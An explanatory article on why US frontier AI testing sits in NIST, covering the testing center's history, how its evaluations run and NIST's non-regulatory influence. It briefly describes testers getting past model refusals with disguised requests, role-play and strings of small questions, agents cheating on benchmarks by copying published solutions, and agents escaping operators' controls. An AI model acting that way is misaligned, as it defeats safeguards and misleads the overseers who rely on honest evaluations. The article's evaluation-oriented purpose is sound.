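# Why US frontier AI testing sits in NIST, a measurement agency without regulatory power

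## What is the federal AI testing center, and what is NIST?

A small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, tests frontier artificial-intelligence models for the United States government. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The office has had three names since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), or "the center" for short. Its staff try to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. When possible, they do this before the model's public release, in a pre-deployment evaluation.

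The center relies on voluntary agreements in which developers give it access to their models, and developers may withdraw that access. It cannot impose fines, delay a release or order a company to submit a model. It is also small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Besides testing American models before release, the center's tasks include helping industry write voluntary standards, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and searching foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways in that a maker could leave for itself. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists these tasks. The center coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies. It is also to guard against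 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is an unusual duty for a measurement body.

### Names and directors

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the center as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was to be led by NIST, and its planned work included evaluating the most advanced models and developing standards for testing them.

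Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. On June 3, 2025, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, Carvao (2025) saw the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The center stayed inside NIST, as MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

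The center's leadership changed quickly in 2026. A new director arrived in April and lost the post within days, the Associated Press reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as NIST director only two weeks earlier. In November he was still both NIST director and the center's acting director.

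The change from CAISI to CAISSI is harder to date, because no separate announcement seems to have accompanied it. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST has kept a topic page on AI since 2017, which is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and which the agency last edited on September 30. The center's new name had appeared in the press by October 12, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a brief report on a plan to move three of the center's senior officials. So the name changed within those two weeks, almost certainly because of the order. The new name differs from a literal substitution, which would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The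 Pentagon handled the same order more formally, announcing on November 13 that its AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which gives the order's number as 14434.

The order, as printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as the technologies that existing law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new word does not change the subject's scope. The center's basic role also looks unchanged. In June 2025 the Commerce Department called it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research, and NIST uses the same phrase for CAISSI. The order does not change historical documents, so the center's older reports keep their older names.

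The center is easy to confuse with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a separate group that NIST also set up under Biden, with about 200 outside partners at its launch in 2024. NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, almost a year after the word was dropped from the institute's name, as The National reported in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

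### A measurement agency and its neighbors

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and the agency took its present name in 1988. Most of its work is unrelated to AI. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and The National credits it with setting American standards for data encryption. Laboratories send it instruments to calibrate and buy its reference materials, which are samples whose composition NIST has measured carefully enough for laboratories to check their own equipment against them. In an overview of its AI work, NIST (2026) listed the center alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, one of the agency's long-standing research laboratories.

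NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot issue binding rules for companies, license their products or fine anyone. Private companies can choose whether to use the measurement methods it publishes, unless another authority makes those methods compulsory.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, also measures things. The Associated Press describes it as running cars with crash-test dummies into walls, analyzing the data, sharing the results with the public and prescribing national safety standards. The testing and analysis are close to what a measurement agency does, but a bad result can have legal consequences. A manufacturer may not sell a new car that fails a federal safety standard, and NHTSA can order a recall if a dangerous defect turns up in cars already on the road. A bad result from the center has no such legal effect on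 an AI model.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, is a third kind of body. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so its specialists know from classified work how skilled attackers get into systems. That knowledge would help in judging whether a model's hacking skills are dangerous. But outsiders cannot check conclusions that rest on secret evidence, whereas a measurement agency normally publishes its methods so that other laboratories can repeat the work.

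The Commerce Department houses both NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which does have regulatory power. BIS administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. It can require a company to apply for a license, deny the application, and penalize a company that ships without a license. The Commerce Secretary therefore oversees one office that has the expertise to test frontier models and another that can give companies orders, but the two have separate staffs and legal powers.

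### How a test runs

The center gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It signed the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, developers let government evaluators use a model, often before release, and frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests). With safeguards in place, a model that could give detailed information about pathogens may decline to answer, so testers would learn how well it refuses but little about what information it could provide.

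Next the evaluators set the model tasks. NIST names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the center's main concerns. A typical cyber task gives the model a computer system with a deliberate weakness and a secret string of characters hidden inside. The model succeeds if it breaks in and returns the string. Biological and chemical abilities are harder to test, because nobody can responsibly let a model help make a real weapon to see whether it works. Testers instead use substitutes, such as expert questions or the planning of harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. A high score on these is evidence of a dangerous ability, but it is weaker evidence than a successful break-in is of hacking ability.

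Evaluators then have to interpret the scores, which is where NIST's measurement practices matter. If a model solves 20 of 40 cyber tasks, its score on those tasks is exactly 50%, but as an estimate of how it would do on tasks of that kind in general, the score has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, even if the 40 are a fair random sample. In its guidance AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should disclose which statistical model they use to analyze results.

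A correct final answer can also mislead. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long chains of actions with little human prompting. An agent that finds a published solution on the web gets the same score as one that works the problem out, and the center has written about such cheating on its research blog. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way. Only someone who reads the whole record of its steps will notice. Kapoor added that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

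The evaluators can also test a model's safeguards. They use the version customers would receive and try to get past its refusals with disguised requests, role-play or long series of small questions. Unlike the earlier tasks, this shows how well the safeguards block access to any dangerous ability the model may have. A developer would want to know before release if an amateur could get past them in an afternoon.

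In the last step, the evaluators report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST calls this "driving voluntary product improvements". The findings also circulate within the government. The center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on the national-security risks of AI, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. The center's own task is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The public has seen little of this work; the center's list of publications at NIST names only a few of the evaluations.

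Several of the evaluations on that list cover models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the numerical parameters and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. The center can test them without an agreement, but it gets them at the same time as everyone else, so it cannot warn anyone before release.

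Similarly, NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. The center, however, can get access to an unreleased closed model only if the developer agrees, even though a warning would be most useful before release. Developers have agreed dozens of times, and have shared versions without safeguards, which they would never sell. They might have been less forthcoming with an agency that could use the results to block a release. But they can also limit or withdraw access, or release the model whatever the tests find.

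## How does NIST exert influence without regulatory power?

Much of NIST's influence depends on other organizations adopting its work. A state copies a NIST document into its law, a department writes one into its contracts, or a court uses one to judge whether a company was careless. The arrangement is older than computers. NIST publishes Handbook 44, a set of technical requirements for commercial scales and fuel pumps. State officials vote on the requirements at an annual conference, and the states then put them into law. When an inspector draws five gallons from a pump in ordinary use, the handbook allows an error of six cubic inches, about half a percent. NIST doesn't inspect the pumps itself, but the state can shut down one that falls short by more than that.

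### The statutory functions

NIST's basic law, section 272 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lists 13 functions and 32 activities, none of which gives it regulatory power. The functions include keeping the national standards of measurement, developing methods for testing materials, equipment and systems, and advising government and industry on technical problems. NIST also works with companies, states and foreign governments on standard practices and specifications. The activities range from calibrating instruments to researching computer security.

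*National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes other laws that add to these functions. One allows NIST to make cooperative research agreements with companies. Another covers goods that come in too many different weights and quantities, but it only lets NIST ask manufacturers to take part in a voluntary standard.

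Congress gave voluntary standards more force in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports*. Section 12(d) requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private standards bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. For example, an agency that wants workers to have safe hard hats can cite the standard that manufacturers already follow, so they don't have to make a separate helmet for the government.

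*OMB Circular A-119* (2016), issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, explains how to apply the act. A "voluntary consensus standard" must come from a process that is open to interested parties and that no single interest dominates. The process must include fair procedures and a way to appeal, and participants must reach general agreement, though not unanimity. An agency that uses a government-only standard instead must report its reasons through NIST. Agencies still keep a good deal of discretion, because under the circular they can reject a private standard as impractical if it would be less useful than another one.

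The circular also covers incorporation by reference, the usual way for a private document to become law. A regulator names the document in a regulation, and companies must then follow it as if its text were part of the regulation. Measurement and testing methods have an advantage here because the office expects agencies to scrutinize them less than standards that involve less objective judgments.

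NIST consults widely on its guidelines, but its staff decide the final text. Most of the guidelines are therefore not voluntary consensus standards, and the 1995 act does not oblige anyone to use them, so any requirement to do so has to come from someone other than NIST. The Commerce Secretary can make one class of NIST documents, the Federal Information Processing Standards on computer security, compulsory for federal agencies. Making most others compulsory takes more steps.

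### How the Cybersecurity Framework became compulsory

The best-known example began in 2012, when the Senate considered mandatory security rules for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. After industry opposed the rules, senators replaced them with voluntary standards, but a filibuster still blocked the bill, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. In February 2013 President Obama instead signed Executive Order 13636, which relied on voluntary cooperation and regulators' existing powers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

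According to *Cybersecurity*, the White House's summary of the order, NIST's job was to gather existing standards and good industry practice into one framework. The White House gave NIST a year to do this and had the Department of Homeland Security start a voluntary program to encourage adoption. But the order also raised the possibility of binding use from the start, by requiring certain agencies to report whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on the framework, and to propose action if current rules were too weak.

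NIST held a series of workshops with companies and published the first version of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. It sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and divided these into 22 categories and 98 specific outcomes. One outcome is that an organization makes backups of its information and periodically tests them. Beside each outcome, NIST listed sections of existing standards that explain how to achieve it. The framework was voluntary. A company that used it could describe its current practices and its goals in these terms, then work on the difference.

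In December 2014, Congress wrote NIST's work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure into the agency's statute, with two limits. NIST may not require companies to use particular security solutions or products, or to design products in a particular way. Federal, state, tribal and local agencies may not regulate a company using information it shared with NIST for this work, although the law leaves existing reporting duties unchanged. A company can therefore describe its weaknesses to NIST with less legal risk than it would face in telling its regulator. A company that shares information with NIST for other purposes cannot assume it has the same protection.

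NIST's cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies in May 2017, when President Trump ordered in the White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017) that each agency head "shall use" it to manage the agency's cyber risk. Agency heads had 90 days to report which risks they had accepted and how they would implement the framework. "Departments and agencies will practice what we preach," said Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The president used his existing authority over the agencies to require the framework, which gave NIST no new power over them.

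NIST documents become binding on private companies mainly through contracts. A clause in Defense Department contracts requires suppliers holding certain sensitive information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements. Suppliers must include the same clause in their contracts with subcontractors who handle that information. A contractor who falsely claims to comply can be sued under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle a Justice Department case alleging that it had failed to meet such requirements, which NIST had written, in defense and NASA contracts.

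NIST also exerts influence through regulators and courts. New York's financial regulator issued cybersecurity rules in 2017 whose core duties closely resemble the framework's five functions, and it can penalize banks and insurers that break them. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that reasonably conforms to the framework, or to one of several other recognized standards, has a defense if people sue it over a data breach. Even without such a law, a plaintiff's expert can cite a NIST guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and the jury can decide how much weight to give it.

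NIST's voluntary guidance can become binding when the government writes it into procurement rules. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, warns that this could happen to a 2026 NIST draft on securing the data centers that train and run AI models, which NIST presents as voluntary. The article points to Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls that contractors already have to implement under federal acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary.

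Wide references to a NIST document in laws and contracts are good evidence of influence, but it is harder to establish how much they have improved security. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2020 that only two of the nine federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure sectors had ways to measure how far their sectors had adopted the framework. Six years after its publication, the government could not say in most sectors who was using it, let alone whether it prevented attacks.

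### Face recognition tests

NIST also tests commercial software, and its Face Recognition Vendor Test is probably the closest precedent for testing AI models. NIST has run face recognition tests since the early 2000s, and continuously since 2017. In 2023 it split the program in two and dropped "Vendor" from its name.

Participation is voluntary and free. A developer compiles its algorithm into a software library that fits NIST's specification, signs a participation agreement, and sends the encrypted file. NIST can run the program but does not receive the source code. Its staff run every submission on NIST's computers with the same photographs and publish the scores under the developers' names. Developers never get the photographs, so they cannot train their algorithms on them, which makes a good score difficult to fake.

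The most influential result came in December 2019, when NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published NISTIR 8280, a study of how face recognition accuracy varies between demographic groups. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots or came from visa applications, immigration benefit applications and border crossings.

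The study covered two tasks. In one-to-one matching, used to unlock a phone or pass a passport gate, the algorithm checks whether two photographs show the same person. In one-to-many searching, it looks for a person in a large database, as when police search with a photograph of an unknown suspect. In either task, the algorithm can produce a false positive by matching two different people, or a false negative by missing a true match.

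In one-to-one matching, Grother and his colleagues found false positive rates that were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Many algorithms from Asian developers did not show this gap between Asian and white faces. The researchers suggested that more varied training photographs might explain the difference, but they had not tested the cause. False positives were also more common for women than for men. False negatives varied much less between groups. In one-to-many searches, where a false match can lead the police to the wrong person, African American women had the highest false positive rates.

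These differences varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, used this in 2020 to argue that critics had exaggerated the problem, while civil-liberties groups used the same study to argue for limits on police use. Both could find support in it because the best algorithms performed so differently from the average one. The data also had weaknesses. For some photographs, the researchers had no record of race and used the person's country of birth instead.

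The study imposed no requirements, but buyers and legislators could use the tests. Virginia did so in 2022, when it allowed local police to use face recognition only if the algorithm had scored at least 98 percent true positives in a relevant NIST test and showed minimal variation between demographic groups. Developers that wanted to sell to those police forces therefore had to submit their algorithms to NIST for testing.

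The main gap in NIST's face recognition testing was that companies could choose not to take part. Amazon, which was then selling face recognition to police, did not submit its algorithm for the 2019 study and said its cloud service did not suit the test's format. Companies that took part could submit a prototype instead of the product they sold. Most still had a commercial reason to submit something, because federal agencies buy a lot of face recognition and look at the NIST rankings.

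NIST has since extended the method of testing on unseen data. In July 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described as a way to grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

### The battery additive affair

A published test result can drive away a company's customers, and the company may then appeal to the testers' political superiors. This happened to NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, in 1953.

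The product was AD-X2, a powder of common salts that its seller, Jess Ritchie of Oakland, California, said would revive worn-out car batteries. The Bureau had tested battery additives for decades and found none useful. It tested AD-X2 and found the same. Ritchie had many satisfied customers and the sympathy of several senators. But a worn battery often recovers somewhat after a long, slow charge, with or without an additive, so the customers' satisfaction did not show that AD-X2 worked. The Bureau compared treated batteries with untreated ones that had gone through the same charging.

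Early in 1953 the Post Office relied on the Bureau's findings to bar Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. The new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had the order suspended and in March forced the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained to a Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it gave no weight to the judgment of the marketplace.

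Scientists protested loudly, and hundreds of the Bureau's staff were reportedly ready to leave. In April Weeks let Astin stay on temporarily while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and in August he reinstated him permanently. That autumn the academy's committee found that the Bureau had done its work well and that AD-X2 had no value.

Astin ran the Bureau until 1969. The affair was a victory for scientific independence, as is often said, but no rule protected Astin. Weeks had the authority to remove him and gave way under pressure from scientists and the press. The academy could also check the Bureau's work because the additive was on sale and anyone could repeat the experiment. Despite the scientific verdict, the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own complaint about AD-X2's advertising in 1956 for lack of proof.

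### Cryptography and the NSA

In cryptography, the threat to NIST's credibility came from a partner, the NSA. The NSA employs far more cryptographers than NIST, so NIST has always wanted its advice, but the NSA also breaks codes and can benefit if other people's encryption is weak.

The advice has had mixed effects. In the 1970s the NSA advised on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the Bureau issued in 1977. Academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables at the center of the algorithm. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack in 1990, the tables turned out to resist it unusually well. But the NSA had also helped persuade IBM that a short key was enough, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

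In the Computer Security Act of 1987, which became law in January 1988, Congress divided responsibility for federal computer security between the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, and the NSA. President Reagan had given the NSA a role in protecting sensitive civilian information a few years earlier, and many in Congress disliked having a military intelligence agency in that role. The act made the Bureau responsible for security standards for the government's unclassified computers, allowed it to draw on the NSA's technical advice, and left classified systems to the defense and intelligence agencies. Under a 1989 agreement, a joint group with three members each from NIST and the NSA reviewed proposed standards, and critics complained that this gave the NSA something close to a veto.

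The worst failure of the arrangement came in 2006, when NIST published four methods of generating random numbers, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption keys are made from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA had promoted Dual_EC_DRBG and supplied its constants, two points, called P and Q, on an elliptic curve.

The generator holds a secret number. At each step it multiplies P by that number and takes one coordinate of the result as its new secret. It then multiplies Q by the new secret, takes a coordinate of that result, drops 16 bits, and outputs the rest. Normally nobody can work back from the output to the secret. But suppose whoever chose the points made P equal to Q multiplied by some number d, and kept d. That person can take one block of output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply each possible point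 by d. One of the results gives the generator's next secret, which the person can identify by checking against a little more output and then use to predict every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out this possibility at a conference in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had kept such a number. NIST left the method in place. It was slow and had few technical advantages, but companies needed to meet NIST standards to sell encryption to the government, and some included the method in their products. RSA Security made it the default in a widely used toolkit. Reuters reported in 2013 that RSA had taken $10 million from the NSA in a deal that included making the method the default. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed method in its products.

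In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. They linked this effort to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised against using the method. It removed the method from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to examine what had gone wrong. In July 2014 they reported that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA, and they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and keep better records of who proposed what. They thought NIST could keep asking for the NSA's advice but needed enough expertise of its own to judge that advice and, if necessary, reject it.

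NIST already knew of a better procedure. From 1997 to 2000 it had held an open competition to choose the successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Cryptographers around the world attacked each other's proposals, and two Belgians won. NIST used a similar public process to select the encryption standards it issued in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers. An open process lets a small agency draw on the expertise of many people with different interests, but it only works when NIST can publish what is being examined. The AI center still works with the NSA, and much of what they test is secret.

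### The power to compel, for buildings

NIST does have compulsory powers when it investigates building failures. After the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send a team to investigate a building failure that has killed many people or could have. The team can enter the site, take evidence, and subpoena documents and testimony. NIST has used the act to investigate disasters including a 2003 nightclub fire in Rhode Island and the 2021 partial collapse of an apartment tower in Surfside, Florida.

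When NIST investigates a building failure, it can compel people to provide information but cannot compel them to change a building. The investigators do not assign legal blame, and federal law keeps their reports out of lawsuits for damages. They send their recommendations to the private organizations that write model building codes, which cities and states may then adopt. After the World Trade Center investigation, one change to the model codes required an additional stairway in new buildings above 420 feet.

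The National Construction Safety Team Act shows that a measurement agency can have the power to demand access. Congress gave NIST that power in a narrow area without making it a building regulator, and NIST kept its other work voluntary. However, the powers apply after a disaster, whereas the AI center wants to examine models before one happens.

### The 2026 draft on uplift

The center's guidance on AI follows the older pattern of public drafts and voluntary use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 31, 2026 on voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. In October, the center, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. These practices draw on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity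 incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

On November 24, 2026, the center opened NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft SP 2400-801, to public comment. Uplift is how much a model's help improves what people can do, which is different from the model's own score. A model may answer difficult virology questions correctly and still add little if its users could have found the answers in a textbook or cannot carry out the laboratory work.

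The usual way to measure uplift resembles a drug trial. Researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to nothing to about 20 points. A larger trial would narrow that range, but it would cost more, and the developer might release a better model before it ended.

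Researchers also have to decide how skilled the volunteers should be, how much practice they get with the model, and whether the other group may search the web. Each choice can change the result, so two laboratories could test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Agreed methods would at least make their results comparable, and NIST has worked on that sort of problem since 1901. Comments on the draft are due February 22, 2027.

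## Why was the testing put in NIST?

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. Gregory Allen, who directed an AI program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, wondered at the time who in the government was qualified to do this. He recalled this when he interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). NIST had tested software for decades, but it had no team that checked whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

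The Biden administration does not seem to have published any comparison of the agencies it could have chosen. Officials gave some of their reasons in speeches. Analysts and former staff later suggested others, some of which are guesses.

### The limits of an executive order

Biden acted through an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. An order can tell agencies how to use the staff and powers they already have, but only Congress can create a new power over private companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that no law allowed it. An order that made developers get government approval before releasing a model would probably have failed for the same reason.

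Congress had not created an AI regulator by 2023. The administration could use an old law, the Defense Production Act, to demand information from developers, and it gave that job to BIS. But it had no obvious legal basis for demanding access to an unreleased model to test it. Any agency doing the testing would therefore have needed the companies' consent, so the administration gave up little by choosing one without regulatory power.

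Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also said she understood why the institute came from an executive order, given how hard it was to get any bill through a polarized Congress. But the order came without money, she said in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*.

### What officials said

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, on November 1, 2023. She said it would build on NIST's long record of producing "scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks" (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). The Department of Commerce gave the same reason in its announcement and added that the institute would support the duties Biden had assigned to the department that week.

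TIME reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the summit that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. That is a general reason for a government to want its own testers, but it doesn't explain why the American ones should work at NIST.

In July 2024, Kelly presented NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage, which Raimondo's speech had not done. Kelly told CSIS that frontier models were so new and changed so fast that the institute had to be nimble, and that this was "why we're not a regulatory organization". Existing regulators could handle particular uses of AI, such as decisions about loans or jobs, while her institute studied the underlying models. She also thought NIST suited the work because its scientists did research as well as testing and guidance, and each could improve the others. For example, if researchers find a better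 way around a model's safeguards, the testers can use it the next week.

Kelly's account is the fullest official one, but she gave it nine months after the decision, and as director she had good reason to describe a legal constraint as a deliberate choice. The decision was probably partly constrained and partly deliberate.

### NIST's earlier work on AI

Congress had given NIST duties on AI before Biden took office. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defense bill, required NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI and develop a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. Congress did not ask NIST to test unreleased models, but because of the act, the agency already had a mandate, an established program and contacts in AI when Biden needed somewhere to put the testing.

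NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias, and organizes the work of achieving them into four functions. Suppose a bank wants a model to help decide who gets a loan. Under "govern", the bank makes someone responsible for the model's risks. Under "map", it works out whom the model could harm and how. Under "measure", it checks how often the model is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for some groups of applicants. Under "manage", it decides whether to fix the model, limit its use or drop it. The framework does not set an acceptable error rate, so two banks could both follow it and reach different decisions about the same model.

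NIST wrote the framework much as it had written its cybersecurity framework, through workshops and public drafts. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's AI program, described the process to a House hearing in the autumn of 2023 and, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, called the framework "exceptionally well-received" at home and abroad. She was praising her own agency's work, but there is other evidence that industry accepted it. The companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House named it as an example of the shared standards they might adopt. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had asked Congress in April 2023 to give NIST $15 million more for AI measurement and standards, calling the idea "shovel-ready."

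In June 2023, NIST started a public working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and about 1,000 people joined. One of the group's four topics was how to check models before their release, which brought NIST closer to the subject the institute would later take on.

NIST also had long experience in designing tests. It began evaluating automated fingerprint systems in the 1960s, and its Text Retrieval Conference lets research groups compare their search software on the same collections of documents. A 2010 study by NIST estimated that without the conference, American internet users would have spent 3.5 billion more hours on searches between 1999 and 2009. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), which defends the institute, uses NIST's face recognition testing as its main precedent.

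These precedents only partly match frontier AI testing. NIST had mostly measured how well software did a useful job, such as finding a document or matching a face, and developers wanted high scores. But a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge can be bad for the developer. These tests also require specialists in those subjects, many of whom NIST had to hire or borrow from other agencies.

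Commerce's part in the July commitments probably helped too. Raimondo had helped to secure them, according to the department, so her staff already knew people at the companies whose cooperation the institute would need. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, wrote in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the government created it mainly to design and run the tests that companies had agreed to. However, he had not taken part in the negotiations, and in the published commitments the companies promised testing by independent experts without saying that the government would do it. The institute still had to negotiate access with each developer.

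### The alternatives in 2023

The best-known alternative was a new agency that would license AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as showing that they could not copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results.

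Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for new drugs, and an agency that could recall a model after release. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of a license because the risk of losing it would give a company a strong reason to behave well. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought the government should instead regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, and she worried that setting up a new one would delay action on present risks. Senator Mazie Hirono could not imagine how a licensing scheme would cover such a vast subject. Altman answered that he meant licensing for much more powerful future systems.

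In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something similar. The law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) explains that their plan would require companies developing sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with an independent oversight body. The body would run a licensing system and could audit companies, according to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by another law firm, Crowell & Moring. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said at a hearing the following week, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress did not enact the plan.

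Congress could have created a licensing agency with the power to stop a release, which NIST lacked, but it would have had to agree on which models needed a license and who would pay for the staff. Some politicians also thought heavy regulation would protect the largest companies, an argument JD Vance made at a Senate hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024).

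The licensing agency Altman proposed would also have needed tests with agreed pass marks, which nobody had in 2023. An agency that bases licenses on poor tests will sometimes block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and a rejected applicant can challenge the decision in court. So even supporters of licensing had reason to want a body like the institute before a licensing agency, or at least at the same time.

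The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, could already sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and order them to hand over documents. In July 2023 the press reported that it was investigating OpenAI, partly over false statements that ChatGPT had made about people. But the FTC usually acts after a product has reached the public, and it cannot require approval before release. Its experience is mainly with consumer harms such as fraud and misuse of personal data, which is of little help in judging whether a model could provide dangerous information about pathogens. It was also an independent commission, so Biden's order only "encouraged" it to consider using its powers on AI. At the May hearing Senator Chris Coons said the existing regulators were short of money and lacked many of the powers they needed.

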